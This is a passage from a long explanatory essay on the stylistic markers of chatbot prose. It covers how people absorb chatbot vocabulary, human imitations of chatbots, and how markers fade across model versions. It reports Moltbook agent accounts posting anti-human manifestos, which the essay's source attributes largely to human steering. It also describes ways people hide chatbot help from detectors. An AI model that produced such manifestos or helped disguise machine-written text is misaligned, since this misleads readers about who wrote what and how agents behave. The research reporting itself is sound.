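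The podcasts also can't show where a speaker picked up a word. "Delve" may have come from ChatGPT, from an article that ChatGPT had polished, or from a colleague who says it. All of these count as absorption, but only the first requires the speaker to use a chatbot.

### "Mug" or "cup"

An experiment can settle what observation can't, because the researchers know what each person heard. Yakura and colleagues registered their plan in advance, recruited people online, and included 496 of them in the analysis. Each person played a guessing game, asking a chatbot questions to find out which of six pictures it had, then described the picture aloud.

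Without telling the players, the researchers made the chatbot use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "mug" or "cup", "repair" or "fix" and "glossy" or "shiny". They chose the words at random for each player, so a person's existing preference for "cup" can't explain the results. After the game, the players did unrelated puzzles for three minutes, then described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present.

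In these descriptions, players used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later chose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words. This is the clearest evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words, because the players spoke without a script or help.

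The study is weaker evidence about markers of AI writing, because the researchers chose pairs of familiar words with no difference in formality. A speaker can easily say "mug" for "cup", but "delve" is rarer, more formal and now notorious. The test also took place minutes after the game, in a single session, so it can't show whether the habit would last a week. No group played with a human partner, either. People borrow words from one another to a similar degree, according to the paper, so the players may have treated the chatbot like anyone else they talk to.

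But a person's friends each have their own favourite words and so influence that person in different ways, while a few chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people in much the same style. The researchers' computer simulation of 2,000 speakers included a single source that never changed its preferred word and was connected to up to a tenth of them. It also shifted the word choice of speakers who had no direct contact with it.

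Anecdotes from heavy users can illustrate the process but not measure it. Simon Willison reads a great deal of chatbot prose and reacts against it; he had a model write a program to highlight chatbot clichés. The a16z essayist who wanted to write "load-bearing" and then decided against it may have picked up the word from chatbots, or may have used it for years. People are also bad at noticing what they have picked up, as the 481 players who noticed nothing suggest.

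### How much absorption would weaken a marker?

Let L be a marker's likelihood ratio before any absorption, and let *a* be the share of human writers who now use the marker as often as a model does, while everyone else continues as before. Then:

new likelihood ratio = L ÷ (1 + a × (L − 1))

| Original likelihood ratio | If 1% of people absorb the marker | If 10% do | If a third do |
|---|---|---|---|
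| 4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.9 |

The strongest markers weaken fastest when people start using them. People hardly ever used a marker with a ratio of 100, so even a few who adopt it raise the human total a lot. Under the formula, if one person in ten writes just like a chatbot, no marker of that style can have a likelihood ratio above ten, however rare it used to be. A moderate marker, such as the invented one with a ratio of 4, would lose half its strength only if a third of people used it as often as chatbots do.

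The measured rises are far smaller than that. If human use of the invented marker increased by 44%, as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts, its ratio would fall from 4 to 2.8. Where machines write 30% of the texts, the chance that a machine wrote a marked text would then fall from 63% to 54%. With the 9% rise in the general sample, it would fall only to 61%. Chatbot words therefore lose more of their value as evidence among people who talk about technology than among the general public, so they are weaker evidence in a technology blog than in a match report.

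Changes in the models have had a much larger effect on "delve" as a sign of AI writing than people's growing use of the word. When GPT-3.5 polished abstracts, the odds that one contained "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals. With GPT-4o they were 40 times as high, and GPT-5 used the word less than people did. A 44% rise in human use would only have lowered the GPT-3.5 figure from 380 to about 264.

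These calculations assume that a rate measured in speech also holds for writing, which is a guess. Writers have time to reconsider a word that sounds like a chatbot, but they also use formal vocabulary more readily than speakers do. Yakura and colleagues counted only single words, and speech contains no em dashes or bold type. Their transcripts could still show whether people now say "it's not X, it's Y", the most notorious chatbot sentence pattern, more often than they did in 2022. That would be the closest thing to a measurement for this pattern.

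## What happens when people imitate a chatbot on purpose?

A podcast host who has started to say "delve" probably doesn't know where the habit came from, but other people imitate chatbots on purpose. Because the public has learned to recognise the style, a process linguists call enregisterment, imitators can copy it from lists and jokes as well as from chatbots. Their texts are entirely human but may contain more markers than a chatbot would use. These imitations also show which features people associate with chatbots, and researchers could compare these with the features chatbots actually overuse.

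### Why people pose as chatbots

Some people imitate chatbots in fiction. In an online discussion called *How can I mimic ChatGPT?*, an author of interactive fiction (games that players read and steer through text) asked which signs of AI writing to copy for a character who speaks only in a bland "AI voice". The author wanted to write the lines by hand because players might object to machine-written text, even in a mockery of chatbots. The replies show what people think of when they try to sound like ChatGPT.

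Parodists exaggerate a style to help readers recognise it. In one of Ken Cheng's spoofs of LinkedIn influencers, an uncle charges his relatives a monthly fee for good Christmas presents and explains this mostly in one-sentence paragraphs. Cheng is mocking people, but a reader who has learned to suspect short, dramatic sentences could easily think a chatbot wrote the spoof.

Forensic linguists know of criminals who sent text messages in a victim's name and copied small habits of the victim's style to mislead investigators, according to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*. Deceit about machines more often involves a service. Kotaku (2026) remarks that much supposed AI depends on poorly paid workers, whose customers may believe that a program is doing the job.

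Researchers and developers also pose as machines. *Turing Test and the Practice of Law* (2020) describes the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a software developer secretly answers users in place of a computer to learn what they want from it, then programs the system accordingly. The developer doesn't need to copy a machine's prose, because the users already think they are dealing with a machine.

### A game of answering as the AI

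Many people do it for fun. Mihir Maroju, a 17-year-old programmer in Puducherry, India, launched the website "Your AI Slop Bores Me" in March 2026. Visitors who choose the "human" tab type a question or ask for a drawing. Visitors who choose "larp as ai" (larping is live-action role-play) receive a stranger's request and have to answer it before the time runs out. Answering earns credits and asking uses them up, so people who want to ask a lot of questions also have to play the chatbot.

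Players at first had 60 seconds to answer, and later 75. The site has a "thinking mode" that allows 150 seconds, a joke about models that reason at length before they reply. About a month after the launch, Maroju said in NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots* that the site had received more than 25 million unique visitors and nearly 280 million hits. These are his own figures, and some visitors may have only looked at the page.

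Journalists who tried the site published some of the answers. Aftermath's *Haha, Now I'm The AI* and Wikipedia's *Your AI Slop Bores Me* (2026) also include some.

| Request | Answer | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Where does air come from? | "the sky" | Kotaku |
| What should I have for dinner? | Raw chicken, as a great source of protein | Aftermath |
| How many Js are in "wikipedia"? | "None you— 23k Nah there's 4" | Wikipedia |
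| What are you reading? | *Twisted Hate*, though *Twisted Games* was better | NPR |
| What do you think of Arlecchino, a video game character? | Her streak of black hair must feel like a stray scarf fibre | Kotaku |

These answers contain almost none of the famous markers. There is no "tapestry", no "it's not X, it's Y", no group of three and no bold label. The one dash comes where a sentence breaks off. Two of the answers do imitate chatbots' mistakes. The raw chicken answer gives dangerous advice in a helpful tone, and the answer about Wikipedia seems to mock the trouble chatbots have had with counting letters, since it starts with the correct number and ends with a wrong one. The reply about *Twisted Hate* doesn't sound like a chatbot, which would normally say it doesn't read novels in its spare time.

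The 75-second limit makes it hard to copy the prose. Someone who types 40 words a minute can write at most 50 words in that time, too few for headings, a balanced list and a hopeful conclusion. Daily Dot (2026) says the countdown produces knee-jerk replies. The examples are also a biased sample, because people share the funniest answers, and Know Your Meme's *What Is The 'Your AI Slop Bores Me' Website?* (2026) reports that many of these refer to memes and pop culture. Some players do attempt the style. Tom's Guide's *Quitting ChatGPT?* recounts its writer's attempt to sound "vaguely robotic" and an answer she received that seemed to her part ChatGPT and part stand-up comedy, but it quotes neither.

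The game can't show whether people are good at imitating chatbot prose. Everyone who asks a question knows that a person will answer it, so the players have no reason to be convincing.

### Visitors who didn't know

Soon after ChatGPT became popular, the Nashville comedian Ben Palmer set up a fake version of it, along with other imitation AI sites whose addresses resembled the real ones. Some people arrived by mistake and typed in requests, not knowing that Palmer was answering them himself.

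In a 2023 sketch, Palmer describes a user in China, where ChatGPT is unavailable, who asked for an article on climate change. Palmer replied that the site was a joke. The user answered, "This is no joke." Palmer gave the address of the real ChatGPT and said he was too lazy to write an article, but the user still asked for help. Palmer then had the real ChatGPT write the article, passed it on, and used AI to translate it into Chinese.

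Palmer made no effort to sound like a machine, and the user kept asking even after Palmer had said what the site was. The web address and the look of the page had probably convinced the user that this was ChatGPT. But this is a single anecdote from a comedy routine, and a person who badly needs an article may not care who writes it. Other visitors did realise that a person was answering. Palmer told NPR that some were angry, while others carried on because they were enjoying themselves. Platforms have since taken down most of his sites.

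In a similar project in 2026, Tucker Bryant built a "chatbot" with no language model behind it and answered the questions himself, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). He began it as an art project to mock people's growing dependence on AI, and it received more than 30,000 requests.

### Moltbook

Readers of Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit that opened for AI agents on 28 January 2026, also believed at first that machines wrote the posts. AI agents are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting a message. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Their accounts discussed whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread widely as evidence of how AI agents behave without human direction.

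Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of the dramatic material. Li's method ignores the wording of the posts and uses only their timing. The software that runs the agents wakes each one at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

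coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an account posts five times, with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The average is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.7, and the coefficient of variation is 0.18. Another account has gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. Its average is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 5.2 and its coefficient is 1.3. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as running on their own and those above 1 as influenced by people.

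Li's measure required accounts to have posted at least five times, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 in the data had. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as unclear.

Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular accounts. The first anti-human manifesto came from an account in the unclear range, but such posts became about seven times rarer after the forum shut down for 44 hours and every agent had to log in again. Li takes this as a sign that the posts depended on people. The phrase "my human" came from the forum's own instructions to agents, and the origin of the posts about secret languages was unclear.

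Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence, because few accounts were clearly autonomous. Li could classify the timing of the first poster for four themes. If a random account from the 9,838 had started each of those, there would be about a 51% chance that none of the four accounts was clearly autonomous.

The shutdown doesn't settle the matter either. Li expected accounts run by people to return first, and reports in one passage that 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours were irregular, but writes in another that the regular agents resumed before the human operators did. Fading novelty could also explain the fall in dramatic posts, since the phrase "my human" became nearly four times rarer too.

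Other evidence that people were involved is more direct. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and an investigation showing that anyone could post as any agent through an unprotected database. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several famous screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist.

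Even if a person was behind a post, they may not have written it. An agent's owner writes files that set its personality, beliefs and posting rules, which 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes as "delegated agency". The owner can also tell the agent to announce a new religion, but a language model still writes the announcement. Only someone who types the announcement by hand and posts it through an agent's account is imitating a machine. Irregular posting times can't show whether a person typed the announcement or told the agent to write it.

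Li judges that the founding post of Crustafarianism, which offered 63 seats for prophets, looks like a human invention because it is so absurd. But a chatbot will also write absurd religious texts on request. Li's data give little support to judging by wording, because promotional language and other content markers were unrelated to whether an account posted regularly. Moltbook is therefore evidence that people steered some machines and posed as others, but it provides very little evidence of how well people can write like a machine.

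### Trying to pass as a machine

In a few experiments, people tried to convince someone that they were an AI. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) mainly covers machines that posed as people, but it also reports a test of the reverse. A judge typed questions into a phone app, and both a person and a chatbot replied. The person tried to pass as the AI, while the chatbot was instructed to persuade the judge that it was the real AI.

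The judges identified both correctly every time, and the researchers conclude that people struggled to copy the chatbot's behaviour. But only three conversations used this set-up, and a judge who guessed would get all three right one time in eight. The researchers must have added the test after first posting the paper in 2022, because the chatbot was a version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023.

In the one conversation printed in the paper, a judge questioned a chatbot and a person imitating one. When the judge asked about age, the chatbot replied that it had none because it was an AI program. The person replied, "I am forever young." Later the judge remarked that the answer was clear. The chatbot offered to take more questions, while the person objected that the remark was not a question. The person seems to have imitated a literal-minded robot from a film and left out the polite offers of help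 that were typical of ChatGPT.

A much larger source is an online game from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, which Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human or Not?*. More than 1.5 million people played it in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with another person or a bot, in messages of up to 100 characters, and then guessed which it was. Many players pretended to be bots, although the designers hadn't asked them to and had hidden each partner's guess to avoid encouraging it.

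People imitating a chatbot often began with "As an AI language model", and variants of that phrase were among the most common phrases in human messages. They also spelled and punctuated carefully, ignored slang and refused to give opinions or personal details. The table shows how often partners thought different players were bots.

| Who was chatting | Partners who thought it was a bot |
|---|---|
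| People, all games | 27% |
| People who used AI-like phrases | 24.7% |
| Very polite people | 30.8% |
| People who used rude language | 13.3% |
| Bots, all games | 60% |
| Bots that used AI-like phrases | 67.9% |

People who used the catchphrases were no more likely than other people to pass as bots. Politeness worked better, though the researchers don't say how many of the polite players were trying to deceive anyone. The game's setup probably hurt the imitators, because Jannai and colleagues had instructed the bots to pose as people, with spelling mistakes and invented life stories. A partner who claimed to be an AI was therefore behaving unlike most of the game's bots.

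That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of phrase made real bots easier to identify. When a bot used AI-like phrases, partners judged it to be a bot 2.7 times as often as they did a person who used them. They must have been responding to something else in the messages as well.

The players whom partners most often mistook for bots used machine-written text, as Palmer did. They saved and reused replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

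### Nobody has tested written imitations

Chat messages of 100 characters have little room for most of the markers that readers look for in essays and articles. There appears to be no published test in which people wrote longer texts by hand in a chatbot's style and readers or detectors then judged who wrote them.

The closest studies cover the reverse case, in which models or people have a reason to sound human. Epoch AI tested detectors on models that imitated human authors. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work, and the researchers warned half of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Readers saw pairs of texts, one by a writer from each group, and chose the one that seemed human. They picked the warned writer's text 54.1% of the time. The groups did not differ on any feature of style or writing behaviour that the researchers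 measured, so the readers may have noticed something that the researchers did not measure.

Neither study shows whether detectors would flag a human-written imitation of a chatbot. A detector that relies on well-known chatbot phrases probably would. Pangram might not, because its developers retrained it on human texts it had wrongly flagged, but nobody has published a test of this.

### What an imitator can copy

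No test is available, so this is an inference. A person who imitates a style on purpose can copy only what they have noticed. Most people have noticed the features on the popular list, so their imitations probably contain too many of the well-known markers, including some that chatbots have largely dropped. The imitations probably also lack the differences in grammar and word distribution that researchers found by counting and readers rarely notice.

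The replies in *How can I mimic ChatGPT?* fit the first part of this. The question already mentioned em dashes, "delve" and "not just X but also Y", and replies added groups of three, bullet points, emoji, bold type and offers of further help. Some participants went beyond wording and formatting, recommending constant praise, repeating the request before answering it, and using a whole paragraph to give one sentence of information. One predicted that the signs would be different in six months, and another thought that the padding would persist after the punctuation changed. Nobody mentioned nominalisations, present participial clauses or the shortage of passives.

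One participant illustrated the style with a 46-word reply to an imaginary user who had suggested replacing method Y with method Z.

| Wording | What the writer copied | What the writer missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are absolutely right", followed by a tick emoji | Instant agreement and praise | Wikipedia's editors see fewer emoji from newer chatbots, at least in headings |
| "wouldn't just be easier, it would be a professional grade solution" | Negative parallelism and a sales pitch | The plain verb "be" appears twice, with no "serves as" or "offers" |
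| "Make the X cleaner" and "Do away with the needless Y", with ticks | A bulleted list of benefits | GPT-5.4 wrote no bullet points by default in Freeburg's essays |
| "Make your product truly stand out" | A third item and an intensifier | In the original, the space before "truly" and the final tick are missing |
| "Your plan is a master stroke" | Flattery and a short, quotable ending | Another plain "is" |

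The right-hand column mostly covers features that a person wouldn't think to check. The reply uses "be" as a main verb four times in 46 words, although chatbots used it less than experts did in academic prose. It has no present participial clause, since "doing it like Z" is the subject of its sentence. It doesn't contain "and", the word that The Economist found chatbots overused most. But it uses the one famous sentence pattern, negative parallelism, once in 46 words, which is more than six times the rate that Boggia counted in speeches by Claude models, about one every 300 words.

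The example illustrates the inference but isn't evidence for it. It is so short that another sentence or two could change all of these rates. The participant also wrote it quickly for a forum, so the missing space may only show haste. And it imitates a chat reply, while most of the grammar counts come from essays, news and academic papers.

One good reason to doubt the inference is that grammatical features occur together. Alex Reinhart, who led the study of 12,000 human texts, points out in a quote in Johndrow's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* that people adapt their writing to the situation. Someone who tries to sound like a chatbot may just write more formally, and formal English contains more nominalisations whether or not the writer thinks about them.

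People can also imitate a style without being able to describe it. In the experiment with "mug" and "cup", players picked up a chatbot's words without noticing, so a heavy user of chatbots may be able to reproduce habits that they couldn't name. The five skilled readers whom Russell and colleagues tested still recognised machine-written articles, by majority vote, when the model had instructions to avoid the signs in a guide based on the readers' own explanations. The model may have left some of those signs in, but the readers probably also knew more about the style than they had written down, and they might be able to write in it too.

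### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could ask people to write 500-word texts on set topics in a supervised room, without internet access. Everyone would first write one text in their own style, because people who learned formal English at school may already write more like chatbots. Then one group would write a second text normally, a second group would imitate a chatbot from memory, and a third would imitate one after reading several chatbot answers. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes a similar step in which models question a "specimen" of another model for as long as they like before trying to pass as it. Several current chatbots would write on the same topics for comparison.

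In every text, the researchers would count famous markers, such as em dashes, "delve" and negative parallelism. They would also count features that few people notice, such as nominalisations, passives, pronouns and lexical diversity. If the inference is right, the group working from memory should use more famous markers than the chatbots do, while their rates for the less noticed features stay close to those in their own earlier texts. If their rates for both kinds of feature move towards the chatbots' rates, the inference is wrong, and imitators are copying more than they can list.

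Ordinary readers, frequent chatbot users and several detectors would then classify the texts with no information about their source. Ordinary readers would probably label the imitations machine-written more often than real chatbot texts, because the imitations would contain more of the signs these readers look for. Frequent users and the best detectors would probably mistake the imitations for chatbot text less often than ordinary readers would.

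The third group, people who had just read chatbot answers, matters most for anyone worried about deceit. If they matched the chatbots on the unnoticed features too, then imitation from memory would fail mainly because people remember the style badly. A determined imitator could get around that by looking at a few real answers while writing.

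## How long does a sign stay useful?

One forum participant expected the signs of chatbot prose to change within six months, which is a reasonable guess. Each new version of a model writes somewhat differently, and writers start avoiding a word once they know it looks suspicious. A sign can therefore stop working soon after the public learns about it.

### Old signs fade and new ones appear

The largest comparison of model versions comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that helps clients get web pages noticed by search engines and chatbots. In September 2026, Druck and two colleagues at the agency compared 10,000 articles by people with 10,000 on the same topics by each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They counted a word, short phrase or sentence pattern as a sign if a model used it at least twice as often as people did and it was common enough to measure. Graphite has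 a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can download its articles and counts.

They found nearly 13,000 signs besides the em dash, and 65% of them belonged to only one family of models.

| Model | What it overuses | Rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" | 12 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | Comparisons such as "less X, more Y" | 82 times |
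| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" | 13 times |

The 65% figure probably exaggerates how different the families are, because a cut-off can separate phrases used at nearly the same rate. If Claude used a phrase 2.1 times as often as people and ChatGPT used it 1.9 times as often, the phrase would count as a sign of Claude alone.

Druck and colleagues also tracked 11 well-known signs, including "delve" and "landscape". The average strength of these signs fell by 21% to 50% between the oldest and newest versions in each model family. They were 29% rarer in GPT-6 Astra's articles than in the human ones. If either Astra or a person wrote an article, these signs are now, on average, slight evidence that the person did.

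But the total number of signs did not fall at OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and only 45% of the signs found in either model appeared in both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Someone who had learned to recognise Sol would have had to learn many new signs to recognise Astra.

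Druck suspects that developers test for the notorious habits and train them out, though he calls this a guess. OpenAI's removal of goblins from its training data would fit that guess. Even if developers remove a few famous habits, the rest of the training process can produce new ones that nobody has complained about yet.

### How far a model's wording is from people's

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, Graphite added it to the comparison, which now covers 9,974 topics. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports 2,548 signs for Opus 5.5, compared with 2,666 for Opus 5 and 3,746 for Opus 4. Some phrases became less common and others replaced them. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which used "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5.

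Graphite also calculated a divergence, which measures how differently two collections of text use their whole vocabulary. The calculation starts with each word's share of all the words in a collection. If every word has the same share in both collections, the divergence is 0, and it rises as the shares move apart. There are several formulas for this. A standard one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is:

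divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q ÷ m)

In this formula, p is a word's share of the human text, q is its share of the machine text, m is the average of p and q, and the sums run over all words. Suppose a language had only the words "use" and "utilise". If people chose "use" 90% of the time and a model chose it 70% of the time, the divergence would be about 0.047. Scores depend on the formula and on the human texts, so Graphite's figures are useful mainly for comparing the models it scored.

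| Model | Divergence from the human articles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 |

Anthropic's newest model in the comparison therefore moved closer to human wording, while OpenAI's moved slightly further away.

Opus 5.5's divergence fell by 19%, but its number of signs fell by only 4%. This is possible because the divergence depends mostly on common words, while a rare phrase adds one to the count of signs and almost nothing to the divergence. The divergence also ignores word order, because it measures only word shares. "Not X but Y" consists of some of the most common words in English, so a model could use it constantly and its divergence would hardly change. A figure for thousands of pooled articles cannot show whether a reader would take one of them for human work.

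Some habits come and go within a few versions. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 rate 1,000 articles by each model for "mannered prose", Anthropic's term for writing that uses metaphor and flourish in place of plain statement. The score rose 19% from Opus 4 to Opus 5, reaching 16.75, then fell to 10.57 in Opus 5.5. The human articles scored 6.65. These are one model's subjective ratings, and they may be biased when it rates prose from its own family.

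### The em dash from one version to the next

The em dash has changed more than any other well-known sign. The table shows Graphite's figures beside those from Freeburg's experiment with 1,000-word essays. Graphite and Freeburg used different requests and subjects, so only large differences between their figures mean much.

| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | Freeburg |
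| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | Freeburg |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% below the human rate | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.92, similar to the human rate | Graphite |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | Graphite |

In 2025 users struggled to get rid of the dash. An article from McGill University mentions that the writer Brent Csutoras failed to remove it from the output of ChatGPT, Claude and other models. But at the rate Graphite measured for Opus 5.5, at most about one in 67 articles of 1,000 words would contain a dash.

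This seems to contradict The Economist, which found in July that Claude used more em dashes than human writers. Gruber (2026) quoted the passage on his blog on 11 August, about six weeks before Opus 5.5 came out, so the magazine must have tested an earlier Claude. The Economist also used journalism and popular novels as its human texts, while Graphite used web articles. Opus 5's rate of 2.92 is about the same as the rate for Graphite's human writers, a little below the average of Freeburg's eight published essays and five times the rate that the Pew Research Center found on web pages from early 2023. All three comparisons can be correct because they use different human texts. Both The Economist and Graphite found that recent versions of ChatGPT use fewer dashes than people do.

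Published writing has not followed the models away from the dash. In *AI-Generated Substacks?*, Brewster (2026) counted dashes in 1,276 essays from 143 leading Substack newsletters. The average essay contained about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and nearly five in the first four months of 2026. Some writers may have used older models that produced many dashes, and others may have picked up the habit from reading. Whatever the cause, if a text came from either one of these newsletter writers or Opus 5.5 in its default style, a dash is now strong evidence for the newsletter writer.

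### "Delve" after people noticed it

Writers also respond when a word becomes notorious. In March and April 2024, two papers led by Weixin Liang listed words that chatbots had made more common in scientific writing and reviews, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing". In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) then tracked monthly word counts in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers submitted between 2018 and 2024 to arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. "Delve", "intricate" and several other notorious words began to decline around April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common, while "is" and "are" continued an earlier decline.

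Another group had attributed the fall of "delve" to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta think authors caused it by avoiding the word, because the fall began before GPT-4o came out and a new model would have taken time to affect published abstracts. They also point out that their own paper naming "significant" had far fewer citations than the two papers that named the notorious words, so fewer authors knew to avoid it.

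This timing argument is good but not conclusive, since developers also adjust their chatbots between named releases. It also doesn't mean that scientists stopped using chatbots in April 2024, because an author can delete "delve" from a chatbot's draft or ask the chatbot to leave it out. When Geng and Trotta told a small version of GPT-4o to avoid four of the notorious words while revising abstracts, it used them less often but did not stop entirely.

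Later data suggest that notoriety explains only part of the decline. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million journal articles from one publisher, MDPI, for 80 words and phrases associated with chatbots. For some of these terms, the table gives the share of articles that contained them at least once.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
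|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

Of Thelwall and Kousha's 80 terms, 30 became less common in 2025. Notoriety alone doesn't explain which ones, since "underscores" is on Wikipedia's list but rose by almost half. The 80 terms include six of the words that Liang's papers named. Four of the six fell in 2025, while "pivotal" and "innovative" rose slightly.

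Changes in the models probably explain much of the rest. Yakura and colleagues found that newer versions of ChatGPT stopped overusing "delve", so even authors who had never heard that the word was suspicious would have seen it less often in their chatbots' text. "Enhance", whose use kept rising, is one of the four general words that Wikipedia's guide still lists for GPT-5.

A declining word can remain good evidence for some time. Thelwall and Kousha estimate how likely it is that a word in an article is there because of a chatbot:

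probability = (share now − share in 2021) ÷ share now

For "delve", this formula gives a probability of about 90% for 2024 and 78% for 2025, even though the share of articles containing the word fell by more than half. "Enhance" appeared in 31 times as many articles as "delve" in 2025, but its probability is only 57% because many scientists already used it. The formula assumes that chatbots produced every extra "delve", so it doesn't account for people who picked up the word themselves.

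### Writers who try not to sound like a machine

Some people now change their prose to avoid being suspected of using AI. A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes Sarah Suzuki Harvard, a Brooklyn copywriter who adds phrases such as "hey yo, for real" and extra exclamation points to her posts. She dislikes this but thinks she needs it to sound human. Druck told Franzen about a presenter who stopped to explain that a person had typed the em dash on a slide.

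Others use the same tricks to hide a chatbot's help. Sean Chou, a technology entrepreneur in Chicago, drafts LinkedIn posts with AI and replaces each em dash with two short ones to make the posts look handmade. Garrett Marcy, an account coordinator in Florida, deletes the dashes from his AI-assisted writing and leaves in the occasional accidental typo. Andy O'Bryan, who runs a group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, now notices when an otherwise perfect paragraph has a lone mistake in the middle. A typo is therefore an unreliable sign of a human author, because honest writers and people hiding a chatbot both have a reason to leave one in.

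Mezeklieva tested how long people can keep finding ways to sound less like a machine. She gave each of 21 news articles, written by GPT-5.2 and about 200 words long, to a chain of five native English speakers. The first person edited the article to make it more convincing as human writing, the second edited the first person's version, and so on. To simulate a model that learns from people's tricks, she had GPT-5.2 imitate each person's edits in other articles, and showed the next person two of the resulting articles as examples of AI writing.

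A chain would have ended early if two people in a row had judged their own edits a failure, but all 21 reached the fifth person. Only five of the 105 participants thought they had failed, and three of those had changed nothing. Four of the five were fourth or fifth in their chains, which may mean the task was getting harder, but five people are too few to show it.

The texts' lexical diversity, which Mezeklieva measured with an index designed to work for texts of different lengths, fell by about 10 points with each person, from starting values between roughly 115 and 290. Participants often replaced a formal word with an ordinary one. One changed "radical overhaul" to "big overhaul" because "radical" felt too formal. Sentence complexity did not change, and mistakes became only slightly more common.

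This loss brought the texts closer to human writing in one respect, because Shan and colleagues found that machine texts have higher lexical diversity than human ones. But the combined vocabulary of the texts at each stage also shrank. If many writers replace the same suspicious words with the same plain ones, their prose may become more alike.

The experiment's main weakness is that participants judged their own success. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes on an article is likely to think it has improved, and no outside readers compared the versions. Mezeklieva also ran no chains in which people edited the articles for another reason, so some of the simplification may come from repeated editing of any kind.

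### Asking people and models to sound human

Outside readers did judge the texts in earlier experiments reported in *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 530 people wrote advice to a friend with relationship trouble, and GPT-4 wrote the same number of pieces. Some of the people, and GPT-4 for some of its pieces, were also told to make the text seem human-written. New participants then rated each piece from 1 (definitely AI-generated) to 5 (definitely human-written).

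The instruction raised the average rating of GPT-4's advice by 39%, from roughly 2.3 to 3.2, and made almost no difference to the human advice. The same thing happened in two more experiments and in a third that tested only GPT-4o, with the models' ratings rising by 17% to 41% across all four. One experiment also tested an instruction to avoid sounding like a language model, in case people didn't know how to seem more human than they already were. It helped the models just as much and again made almost no difference for the people. When the task was to describe a relationship instead of giving advice, the instruction gave the model no clear advantage.

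The models made their prose more casual. GPT-4 replaced "dear friend" with "hey", used more common words, used "I" more often and added expressions such as "lol", though it still made few spelling mistakes. The people hardly changed their writing. Readers already rated their texts as more human than the models', so they may have had little to gain, but their average rating of about 3.5 on a five-point scale left room for improvement.

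The models in these experiments are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. The experiments still show that a model can write in styles other than its default. A list of signs collected from default answers may therefore fail when a user asks for something more casual.

In Daniel Tabach's *Can Humans Detect AI?*, 21 people wrote with the help of the same chatbot, and Tabach warned 12 of them about an AI detector. Judges chose the warned writers' work as human 54.1% of the time.

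With or without the warning, most of the submitted texts were close to word-for-word copies of a chatbot's answer. On average, the warned writers exchanged more messages with the chatbot and spent about two minutes longer on each piece, but this had no visible effect on the features of style he measured.

One writer in the warned group had a large influence on the result. This person never sent the chatbot a message and wrote two pieces that judges picked 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the figure for the warned group drops to 52.1%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fifteen. That estimate understates the role of chance, because it treats the judges' choices as independent although they all concerned the same 41 texts. The experiment does not settle whether a warning helps people disguise a chatbot's prose.

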